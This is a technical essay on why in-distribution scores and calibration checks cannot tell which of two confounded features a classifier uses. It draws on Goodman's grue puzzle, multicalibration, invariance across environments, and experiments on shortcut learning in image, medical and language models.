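Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition seems contrived and mentions a date, since what seems contrived depends on the words we start with. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define green as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", and would find that definition contrived. The two photograph classifiers have the same symmetry. We can describe f_s as copying f_c except on conflict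 inputs, where it subtracts f_c's output from 1, but f_c fits the same description with the names exchanged.

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, traces the supposed novelty of Goodman's puzzle to this symmetry. If the symmetry is perfect, any evidence for the ordinary prediction supports the strange one equally well. Norton argues that the puzzle's dependence on perfect symmetry defeats that novelty. For the photographs, only the scores are perfectly symmetric. A mouth and a row of letters are very different patterns of pixels, and a given network may learn one much more easily than the other.

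The puzzle also has a version in terms of probability. Neth, in *Random Emeralds*, notes that "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make the observations equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio between the probabilities of the two hypotheses is then the same after the observations as before:

P(all green | evidence) / P(all grue | evidence) = P(all green) / P(all grue).

No training photograph helps decide whether the labels follow expression or text. With 10% label noise, a smiling face marked HAPPY has a 0.9 probability of getting label 1 under either rule, so a person who starts at even odds will still be at even odds after a million training photographs.

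Neth nevertheless sees a good reason to favour green, at least when people sample emeralds at random. Suppose they will examine ten emeralds, and "all grue" means that the first five are green and the last five blue. Five green and five blue emeralds can come in 252 possible orders. If the sampling is random and colour is independent of when people look, each order is equally likely, so "all grue" cannot have a prior probability above 1/252. With fifty emeralds, of which only the first five are green, the limit is about one in two million. "All green" has no such limit, because emeralds that are all green can come in only one colour order.

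A defender of grue could try the same argument with grue and bleen in place of green and blue. Neth replies that grue is not independent of when people look. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that two emeralds are both blue and a 40% chance that both are green. An emerald is grue if it is green and comes first or blue and comes second. If someone learns that a particular emerald is grue, the chance that it comes second rises from 50% to 60%. Learning that it is green would leave the chance at 50%.

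This solution does not work for the photographs. Neth's argument requires the unexamined emeralds to belong to the same random sample as the examined ones. Conflict inputs lie outside the training distribution, so the team will never get one by sampling from it. The process that selected the photographs included only two of the four cells, so it is closer to Neth's contrasting case, in which a shady broker who also sells bets on the next emerald's colour chooses which emeralds to show. In that case, it isn't surprising that there is no reason to expect green.

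Goodman's solution was to prefer the hypothesis with the better-entrenched predicate when two hypotheses have the same record so far. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate that covers the same things, to make predictions about new cases. People have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", so his rule favors the hypothesis that emeralds are green.

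In *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2014), Dorst reports the usual objection that appealing to entrenchment describes how people reason without justifying it, and that a word's history is too much a matter of chance to support a logic of induction. Goodman would have rejected the demand for justification, because he held that a rule of inference needs none beyond its agreement with the inferences people accept. Dorst takes entrenchment more seriously than most critics do, but argues that Goodman's own reasoning undermines it. The difficulty resembles one that the philosopher Saul Kripke raised about arithmetic. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Past uses of "green" may likewise be consistent with the word having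 meant grue all along, in which case they do not establish which predicate is entrenched.

Even if entrenchment solves Goodman's puzzle, it gives the team little help, because "smiling" and "has HAPPY written on it" are both ordinary descriptions that people have long used. Goodman classed two conflicting hypotheses as "nonprojectible" if both have supporting cases, no counterexamples and some cases still to come, and neither has the better-entrenched predicate. Neither hypothesis then justifies a prediction about the cases on which they conflict, which is close to the meaning of the hedging classifier's 0.5 output.

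The team can now make an image that separates the two concepts by writing SAD across a smiling face, whereas the emerald forecasters have to wait until after t to make their distinguishing observation.

### Objections to the premises

Perhaps no two features of real photographs agree with probability 1. A team that finds no conflict inputs among 10,000 photographs can be 95% confident only that such inputs make up less than about 0.03% of the distribution. If the features disagree even that rarely, the scores of f_c and f_s can differ slightly, and the exact result no longer applies.

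Even when two features always agree in the training data, a network's estimates of them may not. Suppose a network could learn to read the text correctly on 99.9% of photographs but to recognise the expression on only 95%. The two estimates would then disagree on some training photographs, and a network that read the text would score better than one that recognised the expression. Something like this probably happened with the breast scans, where scanner type was much easier to detect than tumours. The scores do distinguish the classifiers here, but the one that uses the more easily detected feature scores better, whether or not that feature is the intended one.

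The premise about output maps is the least realistic. A trained network rarely produces only two output values. One that responds to faces might output 0.97 for a broad grin and 0.80 for a faint smile, and a rule based only on the words HAPPY and SAD could not reproduce that pattern. Such a pattern could be a clue that the network responds to the face.

Still, Goodman's construction gives any classifier f a twin with the same training scores. The twin outputs f(x) when expression and text agree, and 1 − f(x) when they conflict. The network above gives a grinning face marked SAD an output of 0.97, while its twin gives it 0.03, as a classifier that reads the text would. The two give identical outputs on all training photographs, including those with faint smiles. One can fairly object that the twin has not really learned the concept of text, because it uses both features. The result for graded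 outputs is therefore more about behaviour than about concepts. No score from the training distribution can show what a classifier will do when the features conflict.

The argument concerns only scores computed from a classifier's outputs, so it does not rule out other kinds of evidence from training images. Lee and colleagues point out that visualisation methods can reveal which part of an image matters to each of two classifiers, even on training images where both predict the same label. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, used such a method on three models that answer questions about pictures. The models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data, but the highlighted regions showed that they relied on different visual clues.

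Some tests look like in-distribution tests but use inputs from outside the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive evaluations, in which an examiner modifies an input and records how the output changes. If the team replaced HAPPY with SAD on a training photograph of a smiling face, f_c would still output 0.9 and f_s would switch to 0.1. But the altered photograph is a conflict input, which the training distribution could never have produced.

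More photographs from the same distribution would not help distinguish f_c from f_s, because the two classifiers make their errors on the same photographs. A larger sample does make each score more precise. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of the estimate is 3 percentage points with 100 photographs and 0.03 points with a million. But the difference between the two classifiers' estimated accuracies is exactly zero at both sizes.

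Teney and colleagues use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a data set and the information a model needs to perform as desired. In their example, a model that recognises birds should use shape and ignore the background, whereas for traffic signs or medical images it could be sensible to prioritise colour or texture. Someone has to supply that knowledge, which in their view cannot emerge just from scaling up the data and the networks. They conclude that, without further assumptions, validation scores from the training distribution are not a reliable way to choose a model for use elsewhere.

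Other kinds of data can help. Teney and colleagues mention data from several environments and deliberately altered examples. However, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds that when environments differ too little, it is statistically impossible to recover the features whose link to the label stays the same in all of them. A second photographer who also wrote HAPPY on every smiling face and SAD on every other would leave the same two cells empty. But if a third photographer chose the words by tossing a coin, about 500 of the next 1,000 photographs would be conflict inputs.

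## When the features sometimes disagree: rare exceptions, subgroups and several environments

Real photographers make mistakes. If one of them occasionally writes SAD across a smiling face, expression and text are no longer perfectly confounded, and f_c and f_s can get different scores. Let ε be the probability that the two features disagree on a photograph from the training distribution:

ε = P(c(X) ≠ s(X)).

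The exact result holds when ε = 0. When ε is small, you still can barely tell the two classifiers apart by their overall scores, but you can easily tell them apart with a handful of conflict inputs once someone has identified those inputs.

### How far the scores can move

If the classifiers still share an output map g, they give the same output wherever the features agree. They can therefore differ only on conflict inputs, which have total probability ε.

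Accuracy is the average of a quantity that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Between the two classifiers, this quantity differs by at most 1 on a conflict input and by 0 elsewhere. Therefore

|accuracy(f_c) − accuracy(f_s)| ≤ ε.

The squared errors in the Brier score also lie between 0 and 1, so it has the same bound.

The ECE takes absolute values after averaging, so it needs another step. Weighting each calibration gap by the share of inputs that get that output gives

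ECE(f) = Σ_p | E[(Y − p) · 1{f(X) = p}] |,

where 1{f(X) = p} equals 1 if the classifier outputs p on X and 0 otherwise. Moving a photograph from output p to output q changes two terms of the sum, since Y − p leaves one and Y − q enters the other. Each is at most 1 in size, so

|ECE(f_c) − ECE(f_s)| ≤ E[(|Y − f_c(X)| + |Y − f_s(X)|) · 1{c(X) ≠ s(X)}] ≤ 2ε.

With outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 the bound tightens to ε, because |Y − 0.9| + |Y − 0.1| = 1 for either label.

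The log loss, by contrast, grows without limit as the probability given to the wrong label approaches 1. At a probability of 0.999999, the loss on that photograph is 13.8. Ten such errors would add 0.014 to the average over 10,000 photographs, so a very overconfident network is somewhat easier to catch with the log loss.

### Ten photographs in 10,000

Suppose ε = 0.1% and the labels follow expression, except for the 10% that are wrong at random. Suppose also that smiling and unsmiling faces are equally common, as are the two kinds of conflict input. On conflict inputs, f_s matches the label 10% of the time and its average squared error is 0.73, as in the earlier calculation. Its overall accuracy is 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.8992. Among photographs marked HAPPY, the frequency of positives is also 0.8992, and f_s assigns these photographs a probability of 0.9.

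| Score | f_c | f_s | Difference | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.8992 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.09064 | 0.00064 | 0.001 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.002 |

A test set of 10,000 photographs is far too small to reveal an ECE of 0.0008. About 5,000 of them get the output 0.9, so the observed frequency in that bin has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 5,000), or about 0.004, five times the gap. Even f_c would have a measured ECE of about 0.003 by chance alone. The team would need about 560,000 photographs in the bin, and 1.1 million altogether, to reduce the standard error to half the gap.

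The same 10,000 photographs contain about ten conflict inputs. On each, f_s gives a 90% probability to the label that matches the text, but only about one of the ten has that label. If 90% were correct, the chance of so few matches would be roughly one in 100 million. Checking calibration on these ten photographs alone therefore gives much stronger evidence of the error than checking it on the whole test set.

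If f_c and f_s are the only candidates, one conflict input is enough to show which feature the classifier uses, even without a label. To find such a photograph, the team needs someone to record expression and text separately.

It also needs enough photographs for one to turn up. The chance that n photographs contain no conflict input is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε,

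or about 3,000 photographs when ε is 0.1% and 30,000 when it is 0.01%.

Replacing the outputs 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.8992 and 0.1008 removes even the small pooled gap, giving f_s an ECE of exactly zero on the training distribution. Its Brier score improves by less than a millionth, and on a conflict input it still assigns a probability of about 90% to a label that is right 10% of the time.

Rare exceptions also do little to favor expression over text if the network can read text more reliably than faces, because relying on expression may not lower the average loss.

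### Calibration within groups

A natural response is to demand calibration separately in each of several groups. If G is the group that an input belongs to, calibration by groups requires

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, G = g) = p

for every group g and every output p that occurs in it.

Whether f_s passes the test after recalibration depends on how the team groups the photographs. It passes when the team groups them by text, because each text group has a single output that equals its frequency of positives. It fails when the team groups them by expression. Among smiling faces, only those marked SAD get an output of 0.1008, and 90% of them are positive. Yet the ECE within the group of smiling faces is only 0.0016, because those marked SAD make up a thousandth of the group, so the failure is obvious only if the team looks at that output separately.

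Out of concern for fairness, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) extended calibration to large collections of overlapping groups in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. If a lender predicted that every member of a disadvantaged community had the community's average chance of repaying a loan, the predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would hurt members who were likely to repay. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated on every group in a chosen collection, such as all the groups that a small decision tree can pick out.

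Their algorithm searches for a group and an output value where the predictions are off on average, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more violations. Suppose the collection of groups includes smiling faces marked SAD and unsmiling faces marked HAPPY. The algorithm would find that f_s gives 0.1 to the first group and 0.9 to the second, and would swap the two outputs, which would turn f_s into f_c. This correction requires a program that can already recognise both kinds of photograph, so somebody must have thought of expression and text as separate features.

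The guarantee also requires the groups to be large enough. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' theorem, every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, and the bound on the number of labelled examples grows in proportion to 1/γ^(3/2), so making the smallest group 100 times rarer multiplies the bound by 1,000. Their formal definition also allows errors on a small fraction of each group, so the few smiling faces marked SAD could still get the wrong output even if all smiling faces were included as a group.

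For a group of probability zero, the requirement is vacuous. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write exact multicalibration as

E[(Y − f(X)) h(X) | f(X)] = 0

for every function h in a chosen class. To test calibration on conflict inputs, let h be 1 on them and 0 elsewhere. If the features are perfectly confounded, h(X) is zero with probability 1, and the equation holds for every classifier, including one that outputs 0.9 on all conflict inputs of either kind.

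The functions may also take other values and act as weights. Wu and colleagues cite a result by Kim and colleagues about cases where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label given the input does not. A multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated after such a change if the class includes the ratio of the new distribution's density to the old one's. If the new distribution is the old one restricted to conflict inputs, this ratio is 1/ε on those inputs and 0 elsewhere. With ε = 0.1%, the unweighted average error among photographs marked HAPPY is −0.0008 for f_s, and multiplying by the weight of 1,000 gives the true error of −0.8. The weight grows without limit as ε shrinks, and the ratio does not exist at ε = 0.

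### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) used calibration by groups to correct a classifier that relied on a spurious feature. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, so a classifier can do well by detecting the drain, but such a classifier is of little use for finding untreated patients.

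In the training data, 75% of the images with pneumothorax showed a drain, and 75% of those without pneumothorax showed no drain. About a quarter of the 2,307 training images in the main experiment were therefore conflict inputs. The researchers tested the networks separately on aligned images, where drain and disease were both present or both absent, and on misaligned images, where only one was present.

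A standard network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.995 on the aligned images and 0.23 on the misaligned ones, which means it usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones on the misaligned images. It relied heavily on the drain despite hundreds of exceptions in training. Some reliance was expected because the drain does predict disease in that data, and not using it would increase the average loss.

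Kina and Petersen trace the problem to prevalence, the share of patients in a group who have the disease. If half the training images show pneumothorax, the prevalence is 75% among images with a drain and 25% among those without. A classifier calibrated on each group has to start from these different rates. To undo this, one can convert each output r from the group's prevalence π_g to a common prevalence π*:

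r′ = (π*/π_g) r / [ (π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − r) ].

For example, if π* is 50%, an output of 0.9 for a patient with a drain becomes 0.75, and so does an output of 0.5 for a patient without one. The rest of the image was equally strong evidence of disease in both cases, and the original outputs differed only because of the drain.

The researchers fitted a separate correction for each group on validation images, giving the rarer class more weight. The area under the curve was then 0.73 on both aligned and misaligned images. The correction did not retrain the network, so the network's outputs must already have carried some information about the disease beyond the presence of a drain. The test set had only 100 images, though the researchers averaged over ten training runs. With MedSigLIP, a large pretrained medical model, the correction raised the area under the curve from 0.57 to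 0.87 on misaligned images and lowered it from 0.89 to 0.76 on aligned ones. The model then did better on misaligned images than on aligned ones, which suggests that the correction went too far.

The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, and each group must include patients with and without pneumothorax. Under perfect confounding with clean labels, every patient with a drain has pneumothorax and no other patient does, so π_g is 1 in the group with drains and 0 in the group without. The formula would then divide by zero in both groups, because it divides by 1 − π_g in the first and by π_g in the second. Weighting the rarer class would not help, because each group has only one class.

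Label noise makes the formula usable, but the correction then removes information about the expression along with information about the text. If 10% of the photographs have wrong labels, 90% of those marked HAPPY are positive, so π_g = 0.9. Both f_c and f_s output 0.9 for every photograph in that group, and the formula converts 0.9 to π*. It also converts the 0.1 output in the other group to π*, so every photograph ends up with the same output.

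Kina and Petersen describe reliance on shortcuts as fundamentally a calibration problem. This is compatible with the argument about confounded features, because the miscalibration they plot appears on a balanced test set, where drains no longer predict disease. They say ordinary training tends to make a classifier calibrated on each group at the training prevalence. Someone who checked calibration only on data like the training data could therefore find nothing wrong.

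### Two hospitals

Someone has to name the spurious feature before the data can be grouped by it. Data from several environments, such as different hospitals or photographers, can sometimes reveal the feature without anyone naming it, if its link to the label differs between environments.

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to some patients in each of two hospitals. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in the other 95% are. If each hospital has the same number of such patients, the pooled frequency is exactly 90%, so the prediction is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. The difference between the hospitals suggests that the classifier relies on something whose relationship to illness varies from place to place. With about 150 such patients per hospital,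 each frequency is about two standard errors from 0.9, so the difference is fairly easy to detect.

The same pattern can occur with the photographs. Suppose two photographers supply equally many pictures and the labels always match the expression, while the text matches it on 99% of one photographer's pictures and 81% of the other's. A text-based classifier that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has an ECE of zero on the pooled pictures but 0.09 on each photographer's pictures alone. An expression-based classifier that outputs 1 and 0 is perfectly calibrated on both photographers' pictures.

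Checking calibration in each environment separately can favour a feature that predicts the label less well. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies a simplified version of a task with coloured handwritten digits. The digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both environments, while its colour does so 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. Colour has the better Brier score on the pooled data, 0.1275 against 0.1875 for shape. But a colour-based classifier calibrated on the pooled data outputs 0.85, which is too low in the first environment and too high in the second, whereas a shape-based classifier's 0.75 is correct in both. Ordinary training produces a predictor whose answers follow colour, so if the link between colour and label reverses and colour is right only 10% of the time, the predictor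 is wrong 90% of the time.

Wald and colleagues connect calibration to a property called invariance. A classifier is invariant over a set of environments if each of its outputs goes with the same frequency of positives in every environment where that output occurs:

E[Y | f(X) = p, E = e] = E[Y | f(X) = p, E = e′].

(Here E = e means that the input comes from environment e.) By their lemma, a classifier that is calibrated in every environment is invariant, because both sides of the equation equal p. Conversely, if a classifier is invariant, a single output map can make it calibrated in every environment without increasing its squared error in any of them. The map replaces each output p with the frequency that all the environments share for that output. This cannot increase the error, because the conditional frequency has the lowest squared error among predictors that use only the original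 output.

A constant output can still pass the calibration requirement when all the environments have the same base rate, so Wald and colleagues combine the requirement with an ordinary accuracy loss. Wu and colleagues extend the equivalence by allowing the weights h to depend on the label as well as the input. When the weights are the ratio of each environment's density to the pooled density, multicalibration on the pooled data amounts to invariance across the environments, so group calibration and calibration across environments are two uses of the same condition.

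### How many environments

Calibration in a few environments does not always rule out a spurious feature. Take one such feature, the brightness of a mark that technicians put on X-rays, and suppose that half the patients are ill. In hospital A, brightness averages 0.5 for ill patients and −0.5 for healthy ones, with a variance of 1. In hospital B, the averages are 1 and −1, with a variance of 2. If brightness follows a bell curve among the ill and among the healthy, the log-odds of illness, ln(p/(1 − p)), at brightness x are

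(distance between the two averages / variance) × x.

This equals x in both hospitals. A classifier that uses only the mark and outputs the probability with log-odds x is therefore perfectly calibrated in each. In a third hospital with averages of 1.5 and −1.5 and a variance of 1, the correct log-odds would be 3x, and the classifier would fail the calibration check. If the team deployed the classifier in a hospital where technicians used the marks the other way round from hospital A, only 10% of the patients with an output of 0.9 would be ill.

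Wald and colleagues give the general condition in their Theorem 1. The data contain stable features, whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, and d spurious features, whose averages and variances can change between environments. Within each label, all the features have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, and the stable ones are independent of the spurious ones. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a probability. If it is calibrated in more than 2d environments in general position, it gives every spurious feature zero weight. "General position" excludes coincidences like the one between hospitals A and B, and Wald and colleagues prove that it holds for all choices of environment parameters except a set of measure zero.

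One spurious feature thus requires three environments, and ten require 21. When the spurious features all vary independently and by the same amount within an environment, d + 2 environments are enough for d spurious features, or 12 for ten. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that in a similar linear setting with no more environments than spurious features, a classifier that uses only spurious features can have a lower training loss than the best classifier that uses only stable ones.

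The theorem is consistent with the claim that calibration in training cannot identify which of two perfectly confounded features a classifier uses, because its assumptions rule out perfect confounding. A Gaussian distribution gives every combination of feature values positive probability density, so the training environments contain conflict inputs, and usually many. If a stable feature has the same averages and variance as the mark in hospital A, each feature points to the wrong label for 31% of patients, and the two point to different labels for 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or about 43%.

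### When every environment has the same gap

If expression and text agree on every photograph in every environment, the exact result applies to each environment separately, however many photographers there are. Wu and colleagues' version also does not cover a new environment with conflict inputs, because the training density is zero on those inputs and the ratio of the new density to it would again require dividing by zero.

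Environments can also be uninformative when conflict inputs are common. Suppose colour predicts the label 85% of the time in both environments of the digit task, and shape predicts it 75% of the time in both. A colour-based classifier and a shape-based one can each be calibrated in both environments. Colour and shape point to different labels in many training examples, so the team can easily find out which feature a classifier uses, but the calibration results don't show that colour is the feature likely to fail elsewhere. Randomly splitting one data set has the same problem, because the resulting environments have the same distribution.

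In one model from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/γ², where γ now measures how much the link between the spurious features and the label varies between environments. Halving that variation quadruples the number of examples needed, so a few very different hospitals can be more useful than many similar ones. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, creates this kind of variation by deliberately changing the strength of the spurious correlation between training sets.

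In a simple case, one unusual environment can be enough to reveal that a classifier relies on the text. Suppose 20 photographers supply equally many pictures with clean labels. Nineteen always match the text to the expression, and the last chooses the words by tossing a coin. Overall, 97.5% of the photographs marked HAPPY show a smile, so a text-based classifier with outputs of 0.975 and 0.025 has a pooled ECE of zero. Its ECE is 0.025 for each of the 19 photographers and 0.475 for the last one. The average over photographers is below 0.05, so the team should look at the worst environment as well as the average.

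Wald and colleagues propose a recalibration method that minimises the squared error in the worst environment. Applied to this text-based classifier, it would change every output to 0.5, because no other outputs do as well on the last photographer's pictures. This would remove the unjustified confidence but could not make the classifier recognise smiles.

Their more ambitious method continues training the upper part of a network with a penalty for miscalibration in each environment, so it can change which features the network uses. On tissue images from hospitals absent from training, this raised a standard network's accuracy from 67% to 76%. Only recalibrating the network for the worst environment gave 71%, no better than recalibrating on pooled data, so it's unclear how much of that smaller gain came from comparing hospitals. Results on satellite images are better evidence that comparing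 environments helps. Accuracy in the worst new region was 33% with pooled recalibration, 37% with worst-environment recalibration and 44% with the penalty.

These experiments go well beyond the theorem, which Wald and colleagues regard as motivation for the method and not a full justification. The theorem covers only linear classifiers and assumes exact knowledge of each environment's distribution. Non-linear networks have more ways to pass a test of calibration across environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a non-linear predictor that behaves almost exactly like the best stable one on the training environments but, in an environment far enough from them, gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly all inputs. The construction targets invariant risk minimization, a closely related method that seeks features on which the same predictor is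 best in every environment. In a 2022 talk, *On calibration and out-of-domain generalization*, Shalit, who co-developed the theorem, listed non-linear models and the number of training environments among the open questions, along with whether calibration is a red herring.

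## Experiments on confidence and reliance on shortcuts

When two features agree on every training input, in-distribution scores cannot show which one a classifier uses. Most real data sets contain at least some inputs on which the two features disagree, so in practice the scores might give a clue. Researchers have tested this by comparing trained models' ordinary test scores with their behaviour on inputs where a suspected shortcut (a spurious feature that a trained model relies on) fails. Good scores are weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts, and in some experiments the models with the best scores do worst when the data change. Few of these data sets come close to perfect confounding, though, so the experiments mostly test a looser claim than the exact argument, which assumes it.

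### Retraining with a different random seed

D'Amour and colleagues, who gave underspecified training its name in 2020, also measured its effects. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting values, among other things. After checking that the models scored nearly the same on held-out data, they ran stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness.

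Training a model several times in the same way helps distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best in-distribution model has to use the spurious feature. The resulting models should share a structural defect, but they may behave differently if the training data leave the choice of feature open.

Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days D that an infection lasts. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day whether β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, or β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. But while nearly everyone is still susceptible, each infected person infects βD others, which is 3 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. By the standard formula for this model, the share of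 the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, or about 30% in the first case and 5% in the second. The two pairs of values are almost perfectly confounded until the number of susceptible people starts to fall.

Genetic data come fairly close to perfect confounding. Variants near each other in the genome often occur together, so a model can use any one of a cluster to predict a trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from British data, using different variants from each cluster. All had similar scores on held-out British participants. Their scores on participants from other backgrounds varied much more, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

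The larger experiments used neural networks for images and text. BiT is a large image network, and BERT is a language model from 2018.

| Task and model | Models trained | Held-out score | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition, ResNet-50 | 50 | Mean accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: mean accuracy 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Object recognition, BiT | 30 | Mean accuracy 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: mean accuracy 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
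| Sentence similarity, BERT | 100 | Correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pronoun resolution, BERT | 100 | Accuracy from 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation with gender statistics from 0.26 to 0.51 |

The gender tests measured how closely a model's associations between professions and gender followed US employment figures. A model that associates doctors with men, for example, might rate "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". Some of the 100 BERT models relied on such associations far more than others. This reliance correlated only weakly with test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns.

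Unlike f_c and f_s, these models give different outputs on some ordinary data. On average, two ResNet-50 models from the experiment disagreed on 16% of the standard test images, although their accuracies were almost equal. Because they made their mistakes on different images, someone could tell them apart without a stress test by comparing their outputs image by image.

In an experiment that examined calibration directly, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina, and plotted the calibration of two of them separately for each type of camera. The two networks had nearly identical calibration curves on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different curves on a fifth type that was absent from training. The team could not have predicted this difference from the first four plots, even though it had checked calibration within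 subgroups. The evidence is limited to two networks and 287 images from the new camera, and nobody identified which features the networks used.

A network may also rely on a shortcut that does not improve its test score. In hospital records, the time of a blood test partly reflects how worried the doctors were, because they order routine tests in the morning and extra tests when a patient needs closer monitoring. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury and then altered the recorded times and the selection of tests. Performance fell by different amounts for different networks. But a network trained without the time stamps did as well on ordinary test data as one trained with them, so the networks did not need to rely on the time stamps to do well on that data.

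Getting the same result from every seed is not evidence that the model uses the intended feature. Nearly all the networks trained on coloured shapes preferred colour, and more seeds would probably have produced more networks that did. D'Amour and colleagues accordingly treat variation between seeds as a conservative test, which can detect underspecification but cannot rule it out.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports the same pattern in a speech language model. A two-billion-parameter model was adapted to transcribe speech using 460 hours of recorded audiobooks and six seeds. Its word error rate, roughly the percentage of words it gets wrong, varied between seeds by only 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many volunteers. The seed with the lowest error on audiobooks had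 the highest error on Common Voice, though with six seeds this would happen by chance one time in six. For an eight-billion-parameter version with three seeds, the error rate varied by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect little besides the order of the examples and which parts of the network dropout temporarily switched off during training. When Ginjala and colleagues removed dropout, most of the variation remained. Increasing the clean audio from 100 to 460 hours increased the variation in their main measure of fairness between ethnic groups. Variation fell when they used 960 hours that included more difficult recordings. That would make sense if varied recordings contain more of the combinations that separate one feature from another, but a direct test of variety against quantity was inconclusive.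 They measured only transcription errors, so the experiment provides no evidence about confidence.

### Models with better scores that do worse elsewhere

Researchers often compare models by plotting in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on another distribution on the vertical axis. In the earlier calculation with noisy labels, f_c, f_s and the hedging classifier all had a training accuracy of 0.9 but scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 on the four-cell test set. On this plot they would form a vertical line, the typical pattern for underspecified training.

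The points can also slope downwards, as Teney, Lin and colleagues found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* when classifying tissue images from different hospitals. They took ten networks that differed only in their seed and retrained the last layer of each, recording accuracy throughout training. Within nearly every network, accuracy on familiar hospitals tended to rise slightly while accuracy on a new hospital fell. The pattern was clearer when they trained many versions of the last layer and pushed them to rely on different features. Inverse correlations also appeared in four of the five other data sets they tried.

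They call this misspecification, meaning that the training objective favours a feature that does harm on the new data. Choosing the model with the best in-distribution score can then select the wrong model. This can't happen when the features are perfectly confounded and the network detects them equally well, because the scores are tied. A downward slope therefore suggests that the features sometimes disagree in the training data or that the network detects one more reliably than the other.

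A nearly vertical line of points can also hide downward trends. Teney and colleagues found such a line when they kept only the models trained for ten rounds and put all ten networks on one plot. Someone who saw only that plot would conclude that in-distribution accuracy was uninformative, but within each network, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

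The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a more extreme case. The researchers chose training settings by validation accuracy on data with strong spurious correlations, and measured accuracy separately in groups where the shortcut fails. Accuracy in the worst group was below 10% in several cases. These groups were rare in training but not absent, so the features were not perfectly confounded. The models often classified every training example in the rare groups correctly because they had memorised those examples individually. A team should therefore test a classifier on conflict inputs that were not in its training data.

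### How a shortcut changes confidence

People sometimes expect a model that relies on a shortcut to be overconfident, in which case a calibration check might expose it. Whether it is overconfident on the training distribution is a separate matter from whether it is overconfident elsewhere. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive the size of the effect for an idealised model that outputs the true training probability for each text. Suppose the model predicts a person's occupation from a short biography, and the shortcut S is the person's gender. If the relevant content and the shortcut are independent once the label is known, then

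log-odds of the output = log-odds from the relevant content + λ(s), where λ(s) = ln[ P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0) ].

The shortcut shifts the log-odds by a constant, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If 90% of the positive biographies are of women and 90% of the negative ones are of men, the odds are multiplied by 9 for a woman's biography and divided by 9 for a man's. When the relevant content alone would justify a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the model gives a woman odds of 36 to 1 (97%) and a man odds of 4 to 9 (31%).

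Both figures are correct on the training distribution, so the model is calibrated there and has an ECE of zero. If the model is used on data where gender is unrelated to the occupation, the correct probability is 80% for both people, so the model's figure is too high for one and far too low for the other.

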